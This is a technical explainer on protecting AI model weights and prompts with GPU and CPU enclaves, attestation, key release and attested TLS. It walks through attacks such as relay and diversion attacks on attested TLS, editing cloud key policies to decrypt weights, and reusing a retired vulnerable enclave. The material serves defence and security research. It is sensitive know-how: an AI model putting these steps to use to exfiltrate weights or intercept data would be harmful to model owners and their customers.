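The H100 GPU does not encrypt its main memory, so the weights and prompts stored there are in readable form. This high-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of chips in the same package as the processor. NVIDIA engineers write in Communications of the ACM that the company considers it secure against common physical attack tools. Firewalls control which software and devices can access it. The design therefore relies on access control to protect GPU memory and on encryption to protect the CPU's removable memory modules.

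Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their high-bandwidth memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the B100, a Blackwell GPU, introduces this encryption, but the researchers could not test it because no cloud provider offered the B100 in confidential mode at the time. *CloakLM* (2026) describes the memory on both generations as access-controlled plain text and argues that encrypting it would slow every access too much.

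According to NVIDIA's release notes, the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell product, encrypts the traffic to its memory chips, which are outside the GPU package. The entry for the B200, whose memory is inside the package, contains no such statement. The B200's memory is therefore probably access-controlled but not encrypted, and it is safer for customers to assume this unless NVIDIA states otherwise.

The firewall should be enough either way to stop an operator who works only through software. The difference matters if someone physically opens the package, which NVIDIA counts among the sophisticated attacks that confidential mode is not meant to resist.

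### Attestation step by step

Customers need a way to check that isolation is switched on, because an operator could run the model on an ordinary server and claim that it was in an enclave. Attestation is meant to expose this. RFC 9334, a 2023 document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, defines the roles involved. For example, a law firm might want to send confidential contracts to a model on a rented server with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU.

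| Role in RFC 9334 | Who fills it in the example | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The confidential virtual machine and the GPU | Producing signed evidence about their own state |
| Endorser | AMD and NVIDIA | Vouching for the keys that sign the evidence |
| Reference value provider | The publisher of the inference software, and NVIDIA for the GPU's firmware | Publishing the measurements to expect |
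| Verifier | A program on the law firm's computer | Checking the evidence |
| Relying party | The law firm | Deciding whether to send the contracts |

The process starts before the firm connects:

1. **Measurement.** As the virtual machine launches, the AMD Secure Processor hashes each page of its initial memory. It combines the result with the page's address, type and permissions and with the hash so far, then hashes all of it again. Loading the same pages in a different order therefore gives a different final measurement.
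2. **Challenge.** The firm's program sends a fresh random number. The virtual machine passes it to the Secure Processor with a request for a report. The request has room for 64 bytes of the guest's choosing, so the guest usually submits a hash that covers both the random number and the public key of its encrypted connection.
3. **Signed report.** The Secure Processor returns a report of about 1 KB. It contains the measurement, the 64 bytes, the firmware versions and the security settings, all signed with a key specific to that chip and firmware version.
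4. **Certificate chain.** The verifier obtains a certificate for the signing key. An intermediate AMD key has signed this certificate, and AMD's root key has signed the certificate of the intermediate key. The verifier should already have its own copy of the root certificate, since an attacker on the network could supply a false one. It also checks that AMD has not revoked any of the certificates.
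5. **Comparison.** The verifier compares the measurement with the value that the software's publisher has announced. It also checks that debugging is off, that the firmware is recent enough, that ciphertext hiding is on if the firm requires it, and that the 64 bytes match the firm's challenge and connection.

The firm can tell from the random number that the report is new, and from the connection key that its encrypted connection ends inside the measured virtual machine rather than at a program forwarding a report from elsewhere.

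The GPU produces its own report, with space for 64 measurements, which the virtual machine normally checks before using the GPU. Measuring the GPU's entire state would be impractical, according to the Communications of the ACM article, so the measurements cover selected items that matter most for security. A verifier compares them with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each version of the driver and firmware. Software inside the virtual machine then marks the GPU as ready, and only after that does the GPU accept programs. The law firm can rely on this check because the virtual machine's measurement covers the software that performs it.

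NVIDIA makes the GPU, vouches for its keys, publishes the expected values and offers a remote service that can act as verifier. Customers can instead run an open-source verifier themselves, but it still gets the expected values and revocation data from NVIDIA.

The sequence on Intel TDX is similar, except for how the report is signed. Schambach and colleagues describe how the virtual machine obtains a report from the TDX module and forwards it to a small, separate enclave on the host, which signs it with a key that Intel has certified. This enclave uses SGX, so TDX attestation relies on the older technology.

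In all these cases the firm learns of a problem only after the virtual machine has started, so AMD offers an optional check at launch. The software's owner signs the expected measurement in advance, and the Secure Processor blocks any machine that does not match it. The report then identifies the owner's key, so a verifier can accept any version the owner has approved without needing a list of every valid measurement. This is convenient for software that changes often, but it also lets the key's owner approve a harmful version.

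Once the check succeeds, the law firm can send its contracts. A model owner can use the same procedure before handing over the key that decrypts the weights.

### What a measurement leaves out

A measurement identifies software but does not show that it is harmless. If the publisher's program secretly sends every prompt to an outside address, the chip will still measure it correctly and sign a valid report. The same is true if the program has a bug that lets an attacker in. For models whose theft would be most dangerous, a report by the research organization RAND, cited by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, requires an audit to confirm that the code inside the enclave does not leak the weights.

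The measurement also covers only what the machine loaded at launch, typically the startup firmware, the core of the operating system and its startup settings. It does not cover programs that the machine later reads from disk, files it downloads or changes to memory while it runs, so an attacker who breaks into the guest after launch does not change the measurement.

Engineers can extend the measurement to files on disk. They divide the disk image into blocks, hash each block, and then combine and rehash the hashes until a single value remains. The startup settings contain this value, so it becomes part of the measurement. Whenever the machine reads a block, the operating system checks the block against this value. The same method can cover a model's weights file. This would expose an operator that substituted a cheaper or compressed model. The method cannot cover an agent's notes, because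 they change with use.

### Reproducible builds and public logs

To judge the software behind a measurement, an outsider needs to connect the hash to readable source code. They can do this by compiling the published code, calculating the expected measurement and comparing it with the one in the attestation report. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces byte-for-byte identical files.

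Many builds are not reproducible. A compiler may insert the current time into a program, or the build may download whichever version of a library is newest that day. According to Asad and colleagues, any such difference changes the measurement. Developers avoid this by fixing the versions of all tools and libraries and removing timestamps. If the source code is secret, outsiders can confirm that the publisher's program is running, but they must rely on the publisher or an auditor who has seen the code to tell them what it does.

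Few customers will compile the software themselves, but a public log lets them benefit from the work of those who do. The publisher records the measurement of each approved version in a log that allows additions but not deletions, and the customer's program won't connect to a machine whose measurement isn't in it. A publisher could still release a harmful version, but could not give it to just one customer without leaving a public record that researchers might examine.

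These logs usually arrange their entries in a tree of hashes. To prove an entry is in the log, the log's server supplies one hash for each level of the tree, or about 20 hashes for a log with a million entries. The customer combines them and compares the result with the log's published top value. Customers or independent monitors also need to compare top values with one another. Otherwise, a dishonest log operator could show one customer a version of the tree that nobody else receives.

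### The intended limits

The designs explicitly exclude several kinds of attack. The hypervisor can still observe how long operations take and which pages a guest uses, which can reveal information about the data. AMD largely does not promise protection against physical attacks on the running machine. Asad and colleagues point out that in most clouds the same company runs the hypervisor and houses the hardware. The design assumes that this company may attack through software but will not open the server and tamper with the chips.

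Within those limits, the designers intend the following effect on the operator's four powers:

| Power | Intended result | How the design achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Blocked | The chip encrypts the guest's memory and registers with a key that the hypervisor never holds. Firewalls close off the GPU's memory, and encryption protects its link to the CPU. |
| Change | Blocked | The Reverse Map Table or the TDX module protects memory while the guest runs. Attestation reveals different software at launch. |
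| Copy | Yields only ciphertext | The host may be able to duplicate encrypted memory and disks, but a copy is useless without the key. |
| Pause | Untouched | The hypervisor still allocates processor time, and the operator still controls the power and the network. |

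## Who holds the key that decrypts the weights

An operator who copies encrypted weights cannot use them without the key. An enclave that has just started doesn't have the key either, so it must request the key from a key store. Anyone with enough control over the key store can decrypt the weights without attacking the enclave.

### How an enclave gets the key

The model owner cannot hide the key in the enclave's software, because that software is usually unencrypted and anyone with a copy could extract the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic instead propose a general-purpose loading program that contains no secrets and fetches the key after it starts. Their design can use two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key, which stays in the key store, encrypts the data key. The model owner can keep the encrypted data key next to the encrypted weights. The key store only has to decrypt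 the data key, which is typically 32 bytes long, and not the 140 GB of weights in the earlier example.

The exchange runs as follows:

1. The operator's software starts the enclave and copies the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key into it.
2. The enclave generates a one-time pair of keys. The private key stays in its protected memory, and the public key goes into its attestation.
3. The enclave opens an encrypted connection to the key store and sends the attestation and the wrapped data key.
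4. The key store checks the signature and compares the measurement with its release policy, which lists the conditions an enclave must meet.
5. If everything matches, the key store unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the one-time public key and sends it back.
6. The enclave recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The operator's programs relay these messages but cannot read the data key, because only the enclave has the private key. If the operator substituted its own public key, the signature on the attestation would no longer match.

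A well-built key store never reveals the wrapping key and performs only a few operations, such as unwrapping, so the key is hard to steal. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that access to the weights then depends on permission in the release policy, so an attacker can target the policy instead.

### Three places for the key store

| Location of the key store | Main advantage | Main weakness |
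|---|---|---|
| The operator's cloud key service, in the model owner's account | It may already support release policies for enclaves | An account administrator can edit the policy, and the cloud company can bypass it |
| A machine that belongs to the model owner | The operator has no control over the policy | The model owner must build the store and secure a connection over an outside network |
| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves protected memory | The key is hard to preserve when the enclave restarts |

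Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider the cloud service the most convenient of the three, and they illustrate its weakness with the example of a model owner that uses AWS. An attacker takes over an account belonging to one of the owner's administrators, finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, looks up which key protects them, and edits that key's policy to allow decryption from the attacker's own account. The key store then decrypts the weights. The attacker has not touched the enclave, and its attestation remains valid.

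An administrator could do the same without a break-in. The cloud company doesn't need the administrator's account, because it runs the key store and has network and physical access to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the guarantee fails whenever someone other than the model owner controls the key store and only software rules restrict its use. If a lab puts its weights in an enclave to keep them from its cloud provider but leaves the key in that provider's ordinary key service, it still has to trust the provider.

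Moving the key store to the model owner's machine takes it out of the cloud company's control. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this also eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy, but that seems too strong, because someone who compromises the model owner's administrators could presumably still edit it. The model owner also has to write software that checks attestations correctly. If the software accepts an invalid signature, the operator can replace the enclave with a malicious one and receive the key. An attacker who extracts a key from a genuine chip can forge attestations that even correct software will accept.

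Keeping the key inside the enclave avoids the outside connection, and the enclave can generate the key itself. But some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the key may exist only in encrypted memory, and the enclave has to run without interruption. If the operator cuts the power, the key is lost and that encrypted copy of the weights becomes useless. The operator still can't read the weights, but it can make the model owner start again from another copy.

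Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every decryption, regardless of where the key store is located. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key store offline and connecting it only when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights. An attacker who gained the right permissions while the key store was offline would be unable to send it requests.

### Retired enclaves and overly broad policies

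A release policy can also allow too much even when nobody has tampered with it. Suppose version 1 of the loading program has a bug that lets an attacker run code inside the enclave. The model owner publishes a corrected version 2 but forgets to remove version 1 from the policy. An operator who has kept version 1 can start it on a genuine chip and send its attestation to the key store. The attestation is accurate and the policy still allows version 1, so the key store releases the key. The operator can then use the bug to copy the decrypted weights out of the enclave.

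Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The remedy is to revoke an enclave's access when it is retired, especially if it was retired because of a security flaw. A key store that accepts any version signed by the model owner will still accept the old one, so its policy also needs a minimum version number or a list of blocked versions. The policy should also refuse enclaves in debug mode, since the operator can look inside them.

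Another problem arises when several programs share one attestation. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a confidential virtual machine that runs many containers under Kubernetes. Kubernetes assigns containers to the machine after it launches, so the attestation does not cover them. Two containers on the same machine therefore present the same attestation, and a key store that checks nothing else would give either container the other's key. A customer's developer could deploy a small program in the same virtual machine as the model and use it to request the key to the weights.

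Confidential AI's system adds an identity for each workload to the evidence. The key store can then require a particular program with particular startup settings. The settings matter because a harmless program may have an option that writes its data to a log or a disk.

### Dividing trust on a customer's premises

Key release matters particularly when a lab installs its model on a customer's machines, because the customer is then the operator. In 2026, NVIDIA published a reference architecture for this arrangement, in which the lab delivers encrypted weights and the customer's machine can read them only inside an enclave that has passed attestation. The lab does not see the customer's prompts or the model's answers.

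NVIDIA divides control among seven parties and specifies what each must not be able to access:

| Party | What it controls | What it is not trusted with |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider (the model owner) | The weights, the enclave's software image and the key-release policy | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and operational logs |
| Enterprise data owner | Approved users, data handling and retention | Readable weights, model keys and the model's internals |
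| Platform operator | Physical machines, firmware updates, networks, storage and the launch of virtual machines | Readable weights, model keys and decrypted memory |
| Confidential computing software provider | Attestation software and measurement tools | Model keys, unless it also runs the key-release service |
| Application developer | The application, its permissions and its handling of prompts | Model keys and readable weights |
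| Key-release authority | Expected measurements, the checking of evidence and the key store | Administration of the host or virtual machines, by default |
| End user | Prompts, files and other inputs | The model's internals and administrative control |

Dividing these roles protects the weights only if different organizations fill the critical ones. A hospital that runs a model in its own server room is both the enterprise data owner and the platform operator. If its staff also act as the key-release authority, they can add their own program to the expected measurements and obtain the weights. NVIDIA acknowledges that the design doesn't protect against a compromised key-release administrator.

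In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model provider places its keys and release policy in an on-premises key store, so the keys may be in the same building as the administrators who are not supposed to have them. Confidential AI's example runs the key store in its own confidential virtual machine, which should stop those administrators from reading its memory. The model owner would also need to ensure that the administrators cannot change the release policy.

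The customer also takes a risk, because the lab supplies the software that handles the customer's data. NVIDIA expects the two sides to agree on signed software, permitted network connections, logging rules and a release policy, rather than read all of each other's source code. For more sensitive uses, it suggests source review or an outside audit. Without either, the customer relies mainly on network restrictions to stop a malicious software image from sending data out.

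### The Weight Custody Manifest

NVIDIA's architecture explains how to divide the work, but labs and customers still need a common format for the conditions under which a machine may decrypt the weights. In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE proposed the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that lets a model owner sign those conditions. It is still in developer preview. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* says the standard is meant for companies that fine-tune models on their own data and for labs whose customers insist on running a model on infrastructure the customers control.

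The protected workload first requests a single-use challenge from a key broker, the service that controls the release of the decryption key. Because the challenge works only once, an operator cannot replay an earlier exchange. The workload returns an attestation from the CPU and, if the release conditions require it, one from the GPU. The attestations tie together the challenge, the measurement of the software and the key that will protect the reply. The broker checks their certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness. If they pass, it encrypts the decryption key so that only that workload can read it.

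The model owner can stop releasing the key, for example when a license ends or after someone discovers a flaw in an approved chip or program. But this does not erase the key from an enclave that already has it. The model can keep running there until its next restart, unless the software inside the enclave regularly requests renewed permission and deletes the key if it gets none.

The standard comes with 91 tests in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. They check whether the reference code follows the protocol's rules, using artificial certificates in place of those from chip makers, and do not check the cryptographic evidence from a GPU. The public demonstration is also limited because it runs the broker and the workload in a single ordinary Python program with a placeholder key. A model owner therefore has to test the actual machine separately.

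OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This is better evidence that the protocol works with real chips, although it comes from the company that designed the standard. Help Net Security points out that neither kind of test solves the problem of extracted chip keys.

### Keeping the model owner's staff from the weights

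The arrangements so far assume that the model owner can safely hold the key. RAND (2024) questioned this in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report based partly on interviews with more than 30 experts. It defines five security levels for AI companies, each designed to withstand more capable attackers. SL1 consists of basic measures such as multifactor authentication. The higher levels add rules about who can access the weights and their keys:

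| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Selected requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Opportunistic attackers | Encrypt stored weights and guard the keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Organized criminals and insiders | Give no one direct read access to the weights, and let at most 20 people make copies |
| SL4 | State-sponsored groups and others of similar ability | Generate the weight key inside an enclave, keep it only there, and run only audited and signed code |
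| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | Leave no way to recover a lost key, and keep the weights in an isolated network or in special tamperproof devices |

From SL3 upward, the rules restrict the model owner's own employees. Even authorized researchers must use an interface that makes copying difficult. RAND warns that such an interface needs careful design. For example, a researcher could copy the whole model by repeatedly calling a function that returns a single weight.

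An alternative is to let researchers run any code but limit how much data they can take out. RAND gives the example of 1 GB per month for each of at most 50 accounts. A 1 TB model with 16-bit weights can be compressed to a 4-bit copy of 250 GB. One researcher would need almost 21 years to extract that copy, but 50 working together would need only five months. Their combined 600 GB a year also far exceeds the yearly total RAND suggests elsewhere, which is 1% of the model's size. The limit works well against a single thief, but a company with many such accounts would need smaller allowances.

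At SL4, the enclave holds the only copy of the weight key, so the model owner's administrators can't retrieve it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key store, and effectively only the one inside the enclave meets this requirement. They add that the owner of a dangerous model may want to lock itself out from the start of training. RAND also required protection against physical attacks, which GPU enclaves did not offer in 2024. SL5 also removes any emergency access to the keys, and RAND judged that no company could reach that level at the time.

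Some of the experts thought that weights could not be secure unless a company brought the number of people with access down to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. They disagreed just as strongly about output limits. But they overwhelmingly agreed that enclaves were an important next step for protecting weights.

Two later documents give more detailed rules for parts of this framework. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against 31 kinds of attack and is designed so that a company could introduce the controls within 6 to 12 months. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers the highest level. It is a preliminary draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

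With NVIDIA's current GPUs, the weights are readable in the CPU's enclave as well as on the GPU. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose giving the AI chip its own key storage that the host cannot access. The chip would decrypt the weights only after blocking the host from its memory. The researchers note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the CPU's enclave for memory isolation and for checking code. They also warn that an attacker may be able to extract data by combining individually permitted operations.

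Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, although the Task Force says contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in it. Their involvement suggests the labs take the goal seriously, but it is not evidence that either lab currently prevents its own employees from accessing its weight keys.

### Copies outside the enclave

Key release protects only encrypted copies of the weights. Unless a lab trains its model in an enclave, readable weights exist on the training servers before the lab encrypts them. Other readable copies may exist in backups and on research machines. RAND warns that a thief can steal the weights from a less secure copy even if the rest of the system is well protected. It counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

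Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to deal with copies of the weights left over from training. The lab can secure the training servers as well as possible and destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as it has made the encrypted version. This is simpler, but attestation can't prove that nobody copied the weights first. Or the lab can train the model inside an enclave and encrypt the weights before they leave it. This solves that problem, but every machine involved in training then needs the same protection.

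A lab that runs one model in several operators' clouds has to secure the key release in each, because a thief needs only one copy. Using a separate key for each cloud limits the damage if one key store fails, but that failure still exposes the whole model because the weights are the same in every cloud.

An operator can keep an encrypted copy of the weights for years and wait for a mistake at the key store or a way to break the encryption. Replacing the wrapping key does not help if the data key stays the same, because the data key will still open the old file. Encrypting the weights again with a new data key protects new copies but not those the operator has already saved. For those saved copies, the model owner can only destroy every copy of the old keys and hope that nobody obtained them earlier.

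## Formal analysis of whether attestation identifies the right machine

A law firm that sends contracts to an enclave, or a key store that releases a key to one, relies on the attestation coming from the machine at the other end of the connection. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used formal analysis to show that several published designs and products did not guarantee this.

### Two facts about one machine

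TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind secure web connections, lets a user's client confirm whom it is talking to, and attestation lets it confirm what software is running. The user needs both confirmations to apply to the same machine. For example, an operator could install its genuine certificate on an ordinary server and run a genuine enclave next to it. The certificate and the attestation would both be valid, but the ordinary server could read everything the user sends.

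Attested TLS combines the two checks. Whether it works depends on the order of events in the TLS handshake, the exchange that opens a connection:

1. The client sends a random number and a public value *g^x*, calculated from a secret number *x*.
2. The server replies with *g^y*, calculated from its own secret *y*. Both sides can now calculate *g^xy*, which an eavesdropper cannot. They use it to derive handshake keys, which encrypt the rest of the handshake.
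3. The server sends its certificate and signs the exchange so far with the certificate's private key.
4. Both sides derive application keys from *g^xy* and the record of the handshake. These keys encrypt the actual data, such as the contracts.

The enclave can produce its attestation before, during or after this handshake.

### What a symbolic protocol checker does

ProVerif is a program that checks protocols in a symbolic model, which represents messages as expressions instead of bits. A researcher describes each party's steps and states a goal, such as "the attacker never learns the contract". In this model, the only way to obtain the contract from enc(contract, *k*) is to use the key *k*.

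The attacker in the formal model controls the network and can read, block, alter, resend and combine messages. The researcher can also give the attacker particular secrets, such as a stolen key, to see what fails. ProVerif searches for a run of the protocol that violates the security goal, over any number of simultaneous connections. It may find an attack, prove that the model allows none, or fail to decide. Tamarin, a similar tool, also returns any attack it finds as a counterexample. *PRA-TLS* (2026) uses Tamarin to check a protocol against replayed, altered, forged and relayed attestations.

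For attested TLS, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, state the goal roughly as follows:

If a client accepts attestation *e* on a connection with key *k*₁, and the server issued *e* on a connection with key *k*₂, then *k*₁ = *k*₂.

The goal has three levels, depending on which key *k* stands for. At level 1, *k* is the shared secret *g^xy*; at level 2, the client's handshake key; and at level 3, the client's application key. A protocol that reaches one level also reaches those below it. Level 3 matters most to the law firm because only the application key encrypts its contracts.

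### Diversion attacks

Suppose the firm wants to reach a cloud company's enclave in Frankfurt. An attacker has extracted the attestation key from a chip in another country. The attacker redirects the firm's connection to a machine there and uses the stolen key to sign a false attestation with the expected measurement. The firm accepts it, and the attacker reads the contracts.

In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found this diversion attack in two protocols. Intel's RA-TLS produces the attestation before the handshake, and a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) produced it during the handshake. Both replace the usual certificate with the attestation, so the client never verifies the server's identity. The measurement cannot identify the server because it is the same on every machine that runs the software. The researchers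 warn that one compromised enclave anywhere could therefore endanger all such connections.

Redirecting the firm to an intact enclave running the same software would not reveal the firm's contracts. *TEE Anchor* (2026) therefore argues that redirection is a threat only if the other machine is open to physical attack, and proposes proving which organization owns the machine. An ordinary certificate would stop an outsider who has extracted an attestation key, but not an operator who holds the certificate's private key.

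### Relay attacks

A relay attack uses a genuine attestation, so the attacker does not need an attestation key. In its simplest form, it involves the firm, the attacker and the enclave:

1. The firm opens a connection, which the attacker answers, and sends a random challenge.
2. The attacker opens a second connection to the enclave and passes on the challenge.
3. The enclave returns a valid attestation that contains the challenge.
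4. The attacker forwards it to the firm. The firm finds nothing wrong and encrypts its contracts with a key it shares with the attacker.

The attacker can then forward the contracts to the enclave and return the model's answers, so the service appears to work normally. An operator is well placed to do this because the enclave's traffic passes through its network.

This version works if the attestation covers only the challenge. In the procedure described earlier, the attestation also covers the public key of the enclave's connection, so the attacker needs the matching private key too. With a stolen copy of that key, the attacker can choose a new *y*, sign that exchange as the enclave, and present an attestation that covers the public key used to verify the signature.

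Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet modeled seven ways of binding an attestation to a connection during the handshake. The table combines their list with one from a later draft submitted to the IETF, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026).

| What the attestation covers | Where the researchers found it |
|---|---|
| The client's random number from the TLS handshake | Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, earlier version |
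| A separate challenge | No product listed |
| An early exporter (a value derived from the client's opening message) | No product listed |
| The server's public key | No product listed |
| Challenge and early exporter | No product listed |
| Challenge and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a test implementation from the Confidential Computing Consortium, Meta's updated specification |
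| Challenge, public key and early exporter | A version of the IETF draft standard |

In a message to IETF mailing lists, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, Sardar (2026) reported that none of the seven methods examined prevented relay attacks, even at level 1. The researchers propose a fix that changes the server's signature message and reaches level 2. They believe that attestation during the handshake cannot reach level 3 on its own, because the enclave must send the attestation before the application key exists.

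### Affected products and the vendors' response

The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Its entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, lists only Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware. An attacker must first extract the connection's private key, either through physical access or by exploiting side effects of the processor's work. No patch existed when the entry appeared in March 2026.

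Three of the company's engineers, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, had already acknowledged the problem in *TLS and TEEs*. They write that their protocol is secure as long as the private key never leaves the enclave, but that it should not depend on this one assumption. They also point out that Cocos AI creates a new key for every connection. An attacker would have to extract the key in time to complete that same handshake, which makes the attack considerably harder.

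Cocos AI has since moved to attestation after the handshake, according to the draft's record at the IETF. Privasys, another vendor, did the same in September 2026. The Confidential Computing Consortium's project archived its test implementation in July, and the draft standard was withdrawn by its authors a day later. Edgeless Systems published a security notice, also in July, but Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues still considered its product and Meta's vulnerable in September. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) has a revision dated October 20, 2026, so their assessment of Meta's product may be out of date.

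Meta had previously hired the security company Trail of Bits to review its service. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a related problem that the audit found. Meta's attestations were not tied to a fresh challenge, so an attacker who broke into one session could have reused its attestation indefinitely on a fake server. Meta addressed this problem. The audit did not find the relay attack, and Sardar reports that the auditors had not used formal methods.

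### Whether the hardware is at fault

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, objects to headlines saying that confidential computing is broken. Van Lare argues that the enclave still isolates its memory and signs accurate attestations, but one way of attaching them to a connection failed. This fairly describes the relay attack but not the diversion attack, which starts with an attestation key that someone has already extracted from the hardware.

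Van Lare is a vice president at Anjuna, which sells an alternative. Like key release, it gives a shared secret only to enclaves that pass attestation, and they use the secret to open a private connection. Van Lare says an impostor machine could never obtain the secret. But a machine with a stolen attestation key could pass attestation and receive it, so this design also depends on the hardware protecting those keys.

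Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues describe attested TLS as one of the weakest links in confidential computing. They compare its severity score of 7.5 with scores of 2.5 to 5.9 for several recent attacks on the hardware. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs something like one of those hardware attacks to steal the private key from a product such as Cocos AI. Two physical attacks in their list have no score.

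### Attestation after the handshake

Most vendors address the problem by completing an ordinary TLS handshake, including its certificate check, and attesting afterwards. The client sends a fresh challenge, and both ends calculate an exported value from the connection's secrets. The enclave includes its value in the attestation, and the client checks that it matches the one the client calculated.

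A relay now fails because the attacker has two connections, one to the firm and one to the enclave. Each has its own *g^xy* and therefore its own exported value. The enclave's attestation contains the value from its connection to the attacker, which does not match the value from the firm's connection. Stealing the certificate's private key does not help the attacker make the values match.

The client can repeat the check during a long connection, which attestation during the handshake does not allow. But the connection is already open when the check begins, so the client's software must hold back confidential data until the check succeeds.

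*Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) lists no attacks known to Sardar on this method as of July 2026, but describes the formal proof of its security as ongoing. The evidence for the method was therefore weaker than the evidence against attestation during the handshake, where ProVerif had found specific attacks. The IETF has set up a working group on attested TLS, which *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) describes as the IETF's first whose charter includes formal analysis.

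### TLSLatch

TLSLatch is a separate repair for services whose developers do not want to change their application or TLS software. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, bind the attestation to *g^y*, the public value that the server creates for each connection:

1. The client's opening message passes through normally, and the server replies with *g^y*.
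2. An observer program in the confidential virtual machine confirms that *g^y* came from a local connection. It requests an attestation that contains a hash of *g^y*.
3. Meanwhile, a gate on the client's computer holds back all further outgoing messages, including the contracts.
4. The client hashes the *g^y* it received and compares the result with the attestation. If they match, the gate opens. Otherwise, it discards the messages.

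An attacker who replaces the enclave's *g^y* with a value made from their own secret has no attestation for that value. If they forward the genuine *g^y* instead, they can't decrypt what follows because they don't know *y*. This holds even if the attacker has stolen the service's certificate key. In many older designs, the attestation covers that same key, so stealing it defeats both the certificate check and the attestation check.

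Gu, Chen and colleagues support the design with a written proof. It says that an attacker who controls the network and has the certificate key can learn a random secret of *ℓ* bits with a probability of at most

2^(−*ℓ*) + a negligible amount.

The first term is the chance of guessing the secret. For a 128-bit key, it is about 1 in 3 × 10^38.

The proof assumes that nobody can forge an attestation, that the approved software keeps *y* and the resulting keys inside the enclave, that the client's gate works correctly, and that TLS itself is secure. It covers only full handshakes, so the service must switch off TLS's shortcuts for returning clients. The attestation is also not renewed while a connection stays open. A faster batch mode checks many connections afterwards, by which time the client may already have sent its data to the wrong machine.

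The researchers built TLSLatch on a server with a Hygon processor, a Chinese design with its own form of confidential virtual machine. For small requests of 1 KB, it took 57% to 66% less time than an existing gateway that nests one encrypted connection inside another.

### What the proofs assume

A symbolic proof normally treats cryptography as perfect, so a protocol with a valid proof could still fail if someone found a practical way to forge a signature or calculate *g^xy* from the public values. Anthropic and OpenAI said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) that newly found weaknesses in cryptography posed no immediate threat to the public. The relay attacks succeed even when cryptography is assumed to be perfect.

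The proofs also assume that certain keys stay secret, but a key can be stolen, or guessed if it was generated with poor randomness. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues cite a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return numbers that were not random enough while reporting success. An attacker might then be able to guess a connection key created from those numbers. The attestation would not reveal the weakness, because the chip signs whatever data the virtual machine submits without checking how the key was generated. The researchers do not say that this happened in any attested TLS product.

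Finally, a proof applies to a model of the protocol, and the software that implements the protocol can still contain mistakes. In August 2026, Cocos AI disclosed that its software could accept an attestation from an AMD machine even if the field for the challenge and key was empty. The flaw scored 9.1 out of 10 for severity, higher than the relay attack. That month, Edgeless Systems also disclosed that the policies its software generated did not detect every substituted software image. A client could therefore connect securely to the right machine and still send its data to a program it had not approved.

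## Pausing, rolling back and duplicating a protected machine

Even when a customer connects securely to the right enclave, the host decides when the enclave runs, which files it receives at startup and how many copies of it exist. Encryption does not remove these powers. They matter little for a model that answers single questions and keeps nothing afterwards, but much more for an agent that has a budget, an approval or a record of its past actions.

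### Pausing

The hypervisor can pause an enclave by giving it no processor time, as on an ordinary server. NVIDIA acknowledges that confidential computing "isn't a defense against denial of service." Asad and colleagues write of AMD's design that availability "cannot be enforced against an adversary who controls the power switch." They advise customers to rely on spare machines, several clouds or a service agreement, though a service agreement is again only a promise.

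Newer AMD processors can give a guest a clock that the hypervisor cannot adjust, so software in the guest should be able to detect a long pause after it ends. An agent could then recheck a price or a permission before acting on it. A host can also spy on an enclave by interrupting it so often that it runs one instruction at a time.

### Why an enclave cannot detect a rollback alone

While a confidential virtual machine runs, AMD's Reverse Map Table stops the host from restoring an old page of memory. But that memory is lost when the machine stops, so anything the software needs later has to be on a disk, which the host controls. An Intel SGX enclave can seal this data by encrypting it with a key that the chip derives for that program on that machine. Sealing exposes any alteration, but it does not show whether a file is the newest version, because older versions were validly sealed too.

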